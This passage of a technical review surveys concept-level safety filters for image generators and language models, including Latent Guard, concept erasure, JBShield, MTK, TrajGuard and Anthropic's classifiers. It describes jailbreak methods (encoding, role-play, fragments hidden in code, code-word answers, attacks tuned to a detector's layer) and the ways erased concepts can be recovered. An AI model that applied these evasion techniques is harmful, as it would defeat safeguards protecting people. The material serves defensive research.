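Newer work on Android confirms the decline but suggests it is less steady. One of the classifiers tested in *Moirae* (2026), CL-Malware, was trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and its accuracy fell from 92 percent on apps from 2017 to 62 percent on apps from 2021. *LAMDA* (2025) reports a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017 but better scores for 2019 to 2022 than for 2018, so a classifier's age alone doesn't determine how badly it will do. *McNdroid* (2026) covers 12 years and finds that long-term changes in malware also cause problems for methods designed to adapt to them.

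*Moirae* proposes a system in which AI agents judge an app by watching it run, with no training on older malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent in all five years. However, the agents' underlying models were probably trained on material published after 2021, so this may not be a true test of a frozen system. The system also missed about 23 percent of the malicious apps from 2021, because some malware acts only under certain conditions and the agents didn't always trigger them.

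Keeping up with new malware and resisting an attacker are separate problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured how well classifiers did at both over three years. Retraining on selected new samples gave a time-averaged F1 of 49.8 out of 100, but attacks that exploited full knowledge of the classifier still succeeded 98 percent of the time. Training on deliberately altered malware cut the attacks' success to nearly zero but left F1 at 29.5. With a combined method, F1 was 49.0 and attacks succeeded 0.6 percent of the time. The attackers kept the strategies they had learned at the start, so the result doesn't show how the combined method would do against someone who continued to adapt.

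### Protection in 2026, with updates and the cloud

Current products do very well against common threats with all their features switched on. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) exposed them to live malicious web addresses and allowed both updates and cloud connections. In the version for business products, AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), Bitdefender and Elastic blocked all 200 cases, and SenseOn, in last place, missed nine, for a protection rate of 95.5 percent. By the end of June the test had grown to 400 cases, and AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) gives the best three products 99.8 percent, or one miss each.

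A separate test of 20 consumer products shows how the layers add up. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the testers used 10,000 malicious files and measured three stages:

| Stage | Average stopped | Average missed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without an internet connection | 91.2% | 880 |
| Scan with an internet connection | 96.8% | 320 |
| Scan, then run the files that got through | 99.79% | 21 |

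Panda's scanner detected only 56 percent of the files offline, but the complete product stopped over 99 percent. It also raised the most false alarms, 54, compared with an average of 14.

These numbers are consistent with the weak results of frozen classifiers, because the test conditions were much easier. The testers stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and ran the test in March with the latest updates, so the companies had about a month to find each file and add it to their lists. However, the testers also dropped some files that every product had detected, which made the remaining set harder. According to AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026), a score of 100 percent means only that a product blocked all the widespread malware in that test.

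Keeping part of a detector in the cloud also makes it harder to study, because an attacker no longer has a complete copy to test in private. AV-Comparatives says this stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. They can still submit files and watch the verdicts, but the antivirus company can see those attempts.

### Four predictions for concept-level defenses

If concept-level defenses behave like general malware detectors, four things should be true of them:

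1. They will catch most variants of the harmful requests that their developers had in mind, including wordings that nobody listed. Frequent failures on simple paraphrases would count against this.

2. They will get worse if developers stop updating them. The way to check is to freeze a defense and test it on attacks that appeared later. The decline could be slower than for Android malware if the meanings of words change more slowly than software does.

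3. Attackers who can query a defense will adjust to it, and their evasion rate will be much higher than the rate for a fixed collection of attacks. As with Cylance, one method may work for many different requests.

4. Matching a concept more loosely will raise more false alarms. Testing this requires one defense at several settings, since a better defense can beat a worse one on both kinds of error, as ESET did with Avast.

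## How does blocking a concept differ from blocking a word in an image generator?

A word filter for an image generator searches each prompt for forbidden words. A concept filter compares the prompt's representation with those of forbidden concepts, so it can also catch prompts that use other words for the same thing. In the best-documented comparison, synonyms largely defeated a word filter but had little effect on a concept filter. However, shortening the concept filter's list of concepts sharply reduced its accuracy.

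Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) compared blocking a concept with blocking a word in *Latent Guard*, which introduced a filter of the same name. Newer detectors catch more than twice as many harmful prompts at the same false positive rate, but Latent Guard is still the clearest case to study because it kept the blocklist and changed only how it matches prompts against the list.

A text-to-image generator has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into representations. Most also have a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and, guided by the representations, removes it step by step until a picture remains. Latent Guard checks the representations before the diffusion model starts, so blocking a prompt takes very little computing time. When the Latent Guard paper appeared, the commercial generator Midjourney blocked any prompt that contained certain words.

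### How Latent Guard finds a concept in a prompt

To create training data, the researchers had a language model propose 723 harmful concepts and write short prompts containing them. The model then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm and keep the rest, for example changing "a man gets murdered" to "a man gets kissed". These two prompts differ by one word, so the filter has to learn which part of a sentence makes it harmful. The researchers used 578 of the concepts for training and the other 145 for testing.

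Once trained, the filter handles a prompt in four steps:

1. The generator's text encoder turns the prompt and each concept on the list into representations, with one set of numbers for every token.

2. For each concept, a mechanism called cross-attention weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to that concept and combines them into a summary.

3. The filter measures the cosine distance between the summary and the concept. This is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

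4. If any of the distances falls below a threshold, the filter blocks the prompt.

The second step does most of the work. For a concept that is a single token, cross-attention turns the concept into a query q, and turns each prompt token j into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight of token j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens in the prompt. The summary is the weighted total Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. If the concept is "murder", the four words of "a man gets murdered" might get weights of 0.03, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.85 (invented numbers), so the summary consists mostly of "murdered". The filter makes a separate summary for each concept on the list. Latent Guard runs 16 of these mechanisms side by side and merges the results.

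Training adjusts the queries, keys and values but not the text encoder. It moves the summary of "a man gets murdered" closer to "murder", and moves the summaries of "a man gets kissed", other harmless prompts and harmful prompts about other concepts farther away. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and checking a prompt against all 578 concepts took about a millisecond.

Without the harmless prompts in training, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve fell from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms of the training concepts. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

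### Synonyms and exact wording

To test variation, the researchers had a language model replace the concept in each harmful prompt with a synonym. They compared Latent Guard with a word list, with a comparison of ordinary representations that had no special training, and with a small language model that judged prompts without any list. Half of the prompts were harmless, so an accuracy of 0.5 is chance:

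| Method | Training concepts, exact word | Training concepts, synonym | Held-out concepts, exact word | Held-out concepts, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| Untrained representations | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.572 |
| Language model, no list | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.867 | 0.824 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the evasion rate and the false positive rate. On synonyms of the training concepts, the two rates add up to 90 percent for the word list and 34 percent for Latent Guard. The exact-word and synonym tests used the same harmless prompts, so any drop in accuracy from the first to the second must come from missing more harmful prompts. On synonyms, the word list missed 51 more of every 100 harmful prompts than it did on exact words, while Latent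 Guard missed only eight more. This fits the first prediction from the antivirus record, that general detectors catch most variants of what their developers had in mind.

The untrained representations did barely better than the word list on synonyms, because the other words in a prompt affect its representation too. To handle variation, a filter that reads representations instead of text must therefore also learn to separate the concept from the rest of the sentence.

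The word list outscored Latent Guard in one test, 0.895 to 0.867, where prompts contained the exact words for the held-out concepts. The researchers had told the language model to include the exact word in each harmful prompt, so a word search would miss very few of them. Most of the word list's errors must therefore have been false alarms. If it missed nothing, it flagged 21 percent of the harmless prompts with the 145-word list and 39 percent with the 578-word list. Some of those prompts may have kept a forbidden word after the rewriting. The word list also flagged any prompt that contained an entry's string of letters, so "shoot" would flag a prompt about a photo shoot.

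The test has some weaknesses. A language model chose the synonyms, and some results are strange, such as a police officer who "gun downs pepper balls". Real users can also rephrase a whole sentence instead of replacing one word. On two collections of prompts from other researchers, Latent Guard scored 0.794 and 0.701, against 0.472 and 0.485 for the word list. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, since the threshold was set separately for each collection.

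Liu and colleagues also replaced concepts with nonsense strings that the text encoder represents in nearly the same way. With these strings, Latent Guard's accuracy on the training concepts was 0.829, about the same as for synonyms. But they designed the strings to match the original words in the text encoder, not to get past Latent Guard, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter would work against an adaptive attacker. They warned that people could use the published filter to craft attacks against it.

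### What happens with a shorter list

To see how much the filter depended on its list, the researchers kept the trained filter and deleted entries. They tested it on Unsafe Diffusion, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and on I2P++, which combines harmful prompts with ordinary image captions:

| Accuracy on | Full concept list | 50% kept | 25% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.794 | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.548 |
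| I2P++ | 0.701 | 0.629 | 0.596 | 0.561 |

Removing half the concepts from the list lowered the filter's accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion by 19 percentage points. Further cuts lowered it less, but accuracy would never have fallen to zero, because a filter that flags nothing is still right about every harmless prompt. The filter was trained on all 578 concepts, yet it could not recognize many of the harms in this dataset unless those concepts were also on the list.

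A similar test on the researchers' own synonym prompts shows that one entry can cover others. With 10 percent of the list, accuracy fell from 0.828 to 0.772 for the training concepts and from 0.824 to 0.615 for the held-out ones. The number of entries may matter more than whether the filter saw them in training, because 10 percent of the training list is about 58 entries, while 10 percent of the held-out list is only about 15. With half of the held-out list, or about 72 entries, accuracy on those concepts was 0.777, almost the same as the training list gave with 58.

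Those 58 entries still caught many of the prompts about the other 520 training concepts, probably because the language model had proposed many concepts with similar meanings. A concept list therefore misses fewer harms than a word list of the same length, but it still misses harms unlike anything on it.

Latent Guard's accuracy of 0.824 on held-out concepts shows that an operator can add a concept to its list without retraining the filter. This makes updates faster, for example when adding the name of a new US president after an election, a case Liu and colleagues mention. They call the test "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike the training data, but they put all 145 held-out concepts on the list before testing. The result therefore doesn't show whether Latent Guard catches harms that nobody listed.

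Dropping the list of harmful concepts didn't help either. The researchers trained a second filter of the same design to label prompts directly as safe or unsafe. It scored 0.737 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.654 on I2P++, about 0.05 below Latent Guard on each. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no list is likely to include every harmful concept, and they leave operators of image generators to choose their own entries.

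### Newer filters and their lists

An attacker who knows that a filter compares a prompt with one concept at a time can adjust the prompt until the similarity is just too low for a match. To counter this, *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with the most similar examples in two collections, one harmful and one harmless. Each example has a category label, such as violence or sexual content. The filter now uses examples instead of a list of names to determine what to forbid, but someone still has to choose the examples.

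Other filters work further inside the generator. At each step, many diffusion models predict the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the activations of one prediction from those of the other at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and give averages of the differences to a linear classifier. This is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations as it runs. If the probe flags the request, the generator stops before finishing the picture.

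They compared their detector with Latent Guard on five generators, using prompts for nudity and violence. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, Latent Guard caught 40 to 43 percent of the harmful prompts, and the new detector caught 92 to 96 percent. They also adapted the trainable detectors to 200 harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, then tested both detectors on prompts of this kind. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 14 to 16 percent of them, and the new detector wrongly flagged 5 to 8 percent.

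The new detector had an easier task. The researchers fitted a separate version for each generator and each concept, using 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones. They tested the nudity detector on nudity and the violence detector on violence. The result shows that a generator's activations make listed concepts much easier to recognize, whatever the wording. It doesn't apply to concepts that nobody has fitted a detector for.

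*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, has the same limit. It checks the prompt's representation, alters the representations of borderline prompts so that they produce safe pictures, and checks the picture partway through generation. On the team's own test prompts, between 97.9 and 98.8 percent of requests had a safe outcome across five generators. But the harmful prompts cover only pornography, gore and five cartoon characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. Other copyrighted characters, such as Luffy from *One Piece*, count as harmless. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the system would block other kinds of harm or other characters.

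The team also had to decide where a concept ends. Doraemon is a blue robot cat without ears, and the test set includes a prompt for "a round blue robot animal without ears". A filter based on meaning might reasonably flag this as a description of Doraemon, but the team counts it as harmless because it describes a lookalike rather than the character. A better representation would not settle whether the description is a variation of a listed concept or a different concept, because that is a matter of policy.

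### Comparing the finished picture with a list

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, came with a different kind of concept filter in 2022, which checks the finished picture rather than the prompt. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the filter's design from the public code.

The filter uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. For example, the representation of the word "beach" is close to those of pictures of beaches. The filter compares the finished picture's representation with 17 fixed representations of forbidden concepts, using cosine similarity. Each concept has its own threshold, and the user gets a black image if the similarity to any concept exceeds its threshold. If the picture is close to any of three more concepts, all depictions of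 children, the filter becomes stricter by lowering the other 17 thresholds.

Unlike a prompt filter, a filter that checks the finished picture isn't affected by word choice alone. If "homicide" and "murder" produce the same picture, it returns the same result for both. But the picture itself can vary in countless ways, and the generator has to finish it before the filter can reject it.

The developers published the 17 sets of numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They identified 15 exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter did not check for violence or gore, so violent pictures passed without any disguise. This was true even of pictures of children, because the stricter thresholds applied only to the same 17 concepts.

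Improving CLIP would not have closed this gap, because violence wasn't on the list. The developers said they had hidden the words on the list to spare users explicit language, but this also made the gap harder to find, because people who built products with the filter couldn't read the list and notice what was missing.

### Removing a concept from the model

A filter that ships with a downloadable model is also easy to switch off, because the user has the code. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to change the model itself so that it would no longer draw a forbidden concept. Their method needs only the concept's name and uses what the model has already learned about the concept to remove it.

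A diffusion model looks at a noisy picture x at step t and predicts the noise in it. Let ε\*(x, c, t) be the original model's prediction when the prompt is the concept c, and ε\*(x, t) its prediction without a prompt. The difference between them shows how the concept changes the picture. The researchers train a copy of the model to make this prediction whenever it receives the concept as a prompt:

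ε\*(x, t) − η[ε\*(x, c, t) − ε\*(x, t)]

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one number in the picture, the original model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 for the prompt "nudity", so the concept adds 3. With η = 1, the copy learns to predict 2 − 3 = −1 for that prompt, which is 3 below the unprompted prediction instead of 3 above it.

The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion and gave it 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained from scratch on filtered pictures at great expense, produced 417. A stronger setting removed more nudity but also damaged pictures of ten unrelated kinds of object, such as golf balls and parachutes:

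| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy when a classifier identifies the unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

This damage is the equivalent of a false alarm. An erased model still responds to harmless requests, but the pictures may be worse. Raising η from 1 to 10 roughly halved the remaining nudity but multiplied the damage by almost five.

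The method can erase something close to a word or something closer to a concept, depending on which part of the model the researchers retrain. Retraining only the cross-attention, where the prompt enters the model, removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him, and leaves other styles almost intact. Retraining the other parts removes his style more generally, but also removes elements of it from other artists' styles. The researchers recommend the first option for artists' styles and the second for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

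Some concepts are hard to remove because the model has no clear boundary around them. After researchers erased "church", a classifier still recognized a church in 54 percent of the pictures, down from 74 percent. The model had mostly stopped drawing crosses. Across ten kinds of object, erasing one lowered its recognition rate from 78 to 13 percent on average, and also lowered the rate for the other nine from 78 to 63 percent.

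Later methods keep the basic idea. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, apply it to Flux, an image generator that predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of the change from noise to picture. Their main training target has the same form, with v for velocity:

v(x, c, t) → v(x, t) − η[v(x, c, t) − v(x, t)]

They apply the same formula to whole video clips, where an erased object can otherwise return in later frames, and limit how much each training step may harm other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead searches for a replacement for each erased concept that reduces the side effects. *Obliviate* (2026) applies erasure to generators that build a picture token by token, and generally finds the same tradeoff between stronger erasure and picture quality.

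Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, making Flux ignore the tokens of the forbidden word. The misspelled prompt "Nikke" still produced the Nike brand because it consists of different tokens. The method was a word filter, even though it operated inside the neural network. The representations were not always reliable either. When the researchers searched one of the text encoders in current use for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A developer who wants to block a concept has to check that the chosen representation captures its meaning.

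Erasure also has a coverage problem, because someone has to name each concept and retrain the model to erase it. Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a model from which Gandikota and colleagues had erased sexual content. Two automatic detectors judged 47 percent of the pictures for the Unsafe Diffusion prompts inappropriate with no safeguard, 32 percent after erasure and 3 percent with Latent Guard. Part of the difference is coverage, since those prompts ask for disturbing things besides nudity. The comparison also favors Latent Guard because a blocked prompt counts as a safe picture even if the prompt was harmless.

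Gandikota and colleagues presented erasure as permanent, even for users who have the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Lu, Kriplani and colleagues argue in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) that many methods only steer the model away from a concept and leave its knowledge of the concept in place. More thorough methods did more damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognized those concepts in 52 to 60 percent of pictures after the three most destructive methods, compared with 70 to 75 percent after the four gentler ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues found in *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) that erased concepts can often be recovered, sometimes by accident, when a user fine-tunes the model on unrelated pictures.

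## Can a language model's own activations reveal a forbidden concept?

A language model's activations can often reveal a forbidden concept. Harmful requests tend to shift the activations in a recognizable direction, even when an attacker has disguised the wording, and a small classifier can measure the shift. But the classifier learns this direction from a chosen set of examples, and it may also learn other things those examples have in common, such as a style of role-play.

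A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a detector can read the activations for the answer as well as those for the question. The detector therefore has more data than a filter that checks only a short image prompt.

### Measuring a direction

At each layer, a real model computes thousands of activations for every token. Suppose instead that it computes two, and that a developer records them for two harmful prompts and two harmless ones. All the numbers are invented:

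| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Harmless A | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless B | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

The scores in the last column come from a short calculation:

1. Average each group. The harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (2, 0).

2. Subtract one from the other to get the difference of means, (3, 4), and divide it by its length, which is 5. The result is the concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

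3. Project each prompt's activations h onto this direction. The score is h·v = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, so harmful prompt A gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4.

4. Choose a threshold, for example 3.7, which is halfway between the average scores of the two groups (6.2 and 1.2).

A new prompt with activations (5, 1) scores 3.8, barely enough for the detector to flag it. Any other wording that produces the same activations gets the same score, which is how this method handles variation in wording.

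The score ignores changes at right angles to v. Activations of (9, −2) also score 3.8, although they are far from (5, 1). With thousands of dimensions, an attacker has many ways to change the activations when looking for a wording that lowers the score and still gets a harmful answer. The direction also reflects every difference between the two groups, not only harm. If the harmful examples were all long and the harmless ones all short, v would partly measure length.

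### Two concepts in one jailbreak

A model may refuse a harmful question but answer it when it is wrapped in a jailbreak. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, argue that the model usually still represents the harm despite the disguise, but that the jailbreak adds another concept that outweighs it. They therefore look for two concepts in the model's activations. The toxic concept is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the jailbreak concept is the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts.

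To find the toxic concept, they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random and subtract the activations in each pair. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the direction that accounts for most of these differences. In the invented example, harmful A minus harmless A and harmful B minus harmless B are both (3, 4), so the result is again v. They find the jailbreak concept the same way. They call each concept a subspace, but here each is a single direction.

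JBShield then checks a new prompt in three steps:

1. It takes the activations for the prompt's last token, subtracts the harmless average, and measures the cosine similarity between the result and the toxic direction.

2. It subtracts the average for plain harmful prompts and compares the result with the jailbreak direction. This step may use a different layer, because the researchers pick the layer where the two groups of examples differ most for each concept.

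3. It flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both similarities exceed their thresholds.

For the new prompt in the example, (5, 1) − (2, 0) = (3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with v. For harmless B, the similarity is −0.14. JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both concepts, so it can leave a plain harmful question to the model, which normally refuses it. A harmless request to play a character should activate only the jailbreak concept and pass.

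The researchers also looked up the words in the model's vocabulary closest to each direction. In Mistral-7B, an open model, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts was close to "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer". The jailbreak direction was close to "sure" for attacks that push the model to agree, and to "character" and "persona" for a role-play attack. Overall, the closest words support the researchers' explanation for some attacks but not all. For harmful prompts in base64, the supposedly toxic direction was close to "decode" and "base", so it seems to have captured the encoding instead of the harm. For Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the harmful question, the closest words were "bekan", "implement", "pdata" and "erste".

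They tested JBShield on nine attacks:

- Jailbreaks that people had shared on social media.

- GCG and SAA, which search automatically for a string of characters that makes the model start by agreeing.

- AutoDAN and PAIR, which use a language model to write and refine a cover story.

- DrAttack, which breaks a question into fragments, and Puzzler.

- Translation into Zulu, and encoding in base64.

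Half of the prompts in each detection test were harmless. Across the nine attacks and five open models, accuracy averaged 95 percent and F1 averaged 0.94. The last column of this table comes from a separate test of 850 role-play prompts, in which the researchers had replaced AutoDAN's harmful content with harmless content:

| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any attack | Harmless role-play in which JBShield found the toxic concept |
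|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 82% | 81% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 82% | 9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| Llama2-7B | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| Llama3-8B | 95% | 77% | 7% |

JBShield was most accurate on Vicuna-13B, yet on that model it detected a toxic concept in four out of five harmless role-play prompts. The main test could not reveal this problem because its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from a public dataset. On two of the five models, the direction labeled "toxic" apparently responds to role-play framing as well as to harmful content.

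The headline figures also depend on knowing the attack, because JBShield was calibrated separately for each one, using 30 jailbreaks from that attack, 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless prompts. Analysts similarly derive a generic antivirus signature from samples of one virus family. But when JBShield was calibrated on one attack and tested on another, its accuracy on Mistral-7B was still above 84 percent in most cases. Puzzler was the main exception, with an F1 below 0.2. The jailbreak concepts of different attacks therefore seem to overlap a good deal, unlike the byte patterns of unrelated viruses.

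### Changing the activations

When JBShield flags a prompt, it also adds a multiple of the toxic direction to the model's activations and subtracts a multiple of the jailbreak direction. The multiple is the gap between the average projections of the two groups. In the invented example, this gap is 6.2 − 1.2 = 5, so JBShield would add 5v, or (3, 4).

Strengthening a harmful concept helps the model refuse because safety training has taught it to refuse when that concept is active. Across the five models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61 to 2 percent. With only one of the two changes, it was 12 or 13 percent, so both contribute. Mistral-7B remained the weakest, with 10 percent of attacks succeeding.

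Other methods suppress the harmful concept itself. The simplest way is to remove whatever part of the activations lies along its direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For harmful prompt B, this turns (6, 3) into (2.4, −1.8), which has a score of zero. CALM, a 2025 method, uses this kind of projection while the model runs. It removes the toxic concept to try to leave the model without the material for a harmful answer, whereas JBShield strengthens the concept to trigger a refusal.

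Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, make the change permanent through fine-tuning. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those on harmless text close to what they were. If the model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations no longer let it continue coherently.

Some newer methods adjust when they intervene as the model runs. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses each layer's representations to estimate how susceptible that layer is to a jailbreak, then skips the layers with the strongest signs of attack. *TERM* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, to guide changes to the activations as the model generates text.

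Detection and suppression suit different situations. A detector gives the operator a score to log and a threshold to adjust, and a person can review what it flags. Permanent suppression offers none of these, and it can affect harmless requests, as when concept erasure damaged pictures of golf balls and parachutes. JBShield limits this damage by changing activations only after a detection, and it lowered results on a general knowledge test by less than 2 percent. However, as with image generators, people who download a model can switch off a detector more easily than they can undo a permanent change.

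Even permanently changing a model doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined language models trained to "unlearn" hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appear to hide the facts instead of removing them, much as Lu and colleagues found for erased concepts in image generators.

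### Following a request through the layers

JBShield reads each concept at one layer. An attacker who knows which layer a detector reads can search for a prompt that looks harmless there and still produces a harmful answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tried this kind of attack on four detectors that use a model's internal signals, though not on JBShield. The detectors caught between 0 and 28 percent of the attacks.

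Their own detector, MTK, follows a prompt through every layer. It has a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt and notes where the nearest harmless reference comes in the order. If the closest 39 references are all harmful, the rank at that layer is 40. (In practice MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references.) The ranks from all the layers form a sequence, such as these invented ones for a model with five layers:

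| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 4 | 40 | 210 | 35 | 2 |

A harmless prompt's activations usually stay near those of other harmless prompts in every layer. A jailbreak's activations tend to be near those of harmful prompts in some layers and near those of harmless ones later, when the model is about to comply. A detector that read only layer 5 would barely distinguish the two. MTK passes the whole layer-by-layer sequence to an algorithm that has learned what harmless sequences look like and flags unusual ones.

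This makes it harder for an attacker to hide from the detector in a single layer. MTK caught 76 percent of attacks aimed specifically at it on Llama2-7B and 85 percent on Vicuna-7B. It also reduces false alarms on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" When set to catch 95 percent of ordinary GCG jailbreaks on Llama2-7B, it flagged 2 percent of these prompts. But a quarter of the harmless prompts it used as references were of this kind, so the improvement partly depends on having collected them. Adding similar prompts to other detectors' training data usually reduced their false alarms too, but they also caught fewer jailbreaks.

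*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) finds that signs of a jailbreak are strongest in the middle of the network and weaker at the end, where the model is preparing its next token. This is another reason to examine more than the last layer.

A prompt can also look harmless at every layer until the model begins to answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, deal with this by following the activations from token to token as the answer appears. They first use 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to estimate a harmless and a harmful region at each of eight layers. For every new token, the risk score at a layer is

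risk = distance from the harmless region − distance from the harmful region

TrajGuard averages this score over the eight layers and a moving window of eight tokens. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses a language model to check whether the text so far is unsafe. If the check finds the text safe, TrajGuard resets the score to its starting value and lets the answer continue.

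At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often overlapped with those for harmless prompts, then drifted toward the harmful region as the answer became more specific. This happened almost immediately on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B. TrajGuard stopped an average of 95 percent of attacks across 12 attack types and four open models, with false alarms on fewer than 1.5 percent of harmless requests. All these experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, so the exact layers and delays may differ in larger ones.

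### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to protect commercial models in this way. The original 2025 version used only text. Its "constitution" was a set of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such rules might allow an explanation of how vaccines work but forbid instructions for making a virus more contagious. A language model wrote many example conversations from the rules, and Anthropic trained classifiers on them. Because one rule can produce examples in many wordings, the classifiers learn far more variants than the rule writers could list.

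One classifier in the system read the user's prompt, and another read the model's answer without seeing the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long piece of code and ask the model to put them together, so that the prompt contains no harmful sentence. The attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

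Like an encrypted virus, a disguised answer looks harmless by itself, and the prompt contains the key for reading it. The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads each new part of the answer in the context of everything before it. A sentence about food flavorings looks different after a request to use "food flavorings" to mean chemicals. In red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its flaws, the classifier roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

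Disguising a question can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions using two of these attacks. It answered 74 percent correctly without a disguise, but only 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability. By contrast, most of the malware that Moser and colleagues disguised still worked, although the programs became larger and sometimes slower.

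### A probe for every token

The exchange classifier is a separate language model, so running it on every conversation is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, an activation probe that makes its decision from a weighted sum. It costs almost nothing to run because the protected model has already computed the activations. At token t, the probe calculates a score and converts it into a probability of harm:

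zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from every layer at that token, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The product w·ψₜ works like the projection in the first example, except that the direction is learned in training rather than calculated as a difference of means. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming, a probe that read every layer let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

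A single odd token can produce a high score, so training uses the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The average is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, so the probe still classifies the text as harmless. In deployment, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens less and less weight and stores only one number.

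Training is also harder because each label applies to a whole exchange. A conversation about making a dangerous chemical might open with a harmless paragraph on laboratory safety, and a harmless conversation might open the same way. If training counted every token equally, it would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 for the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

The solution is a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and this version gives each position the weight

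aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all scored positions and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. Here are invented scores for three positions in a harmful exchange. The penalty at each position is −ln of the probability the probe gave to the correct label:

| Position | Averaged score | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
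| Opening | −4 | 4.02 | 0.1% |
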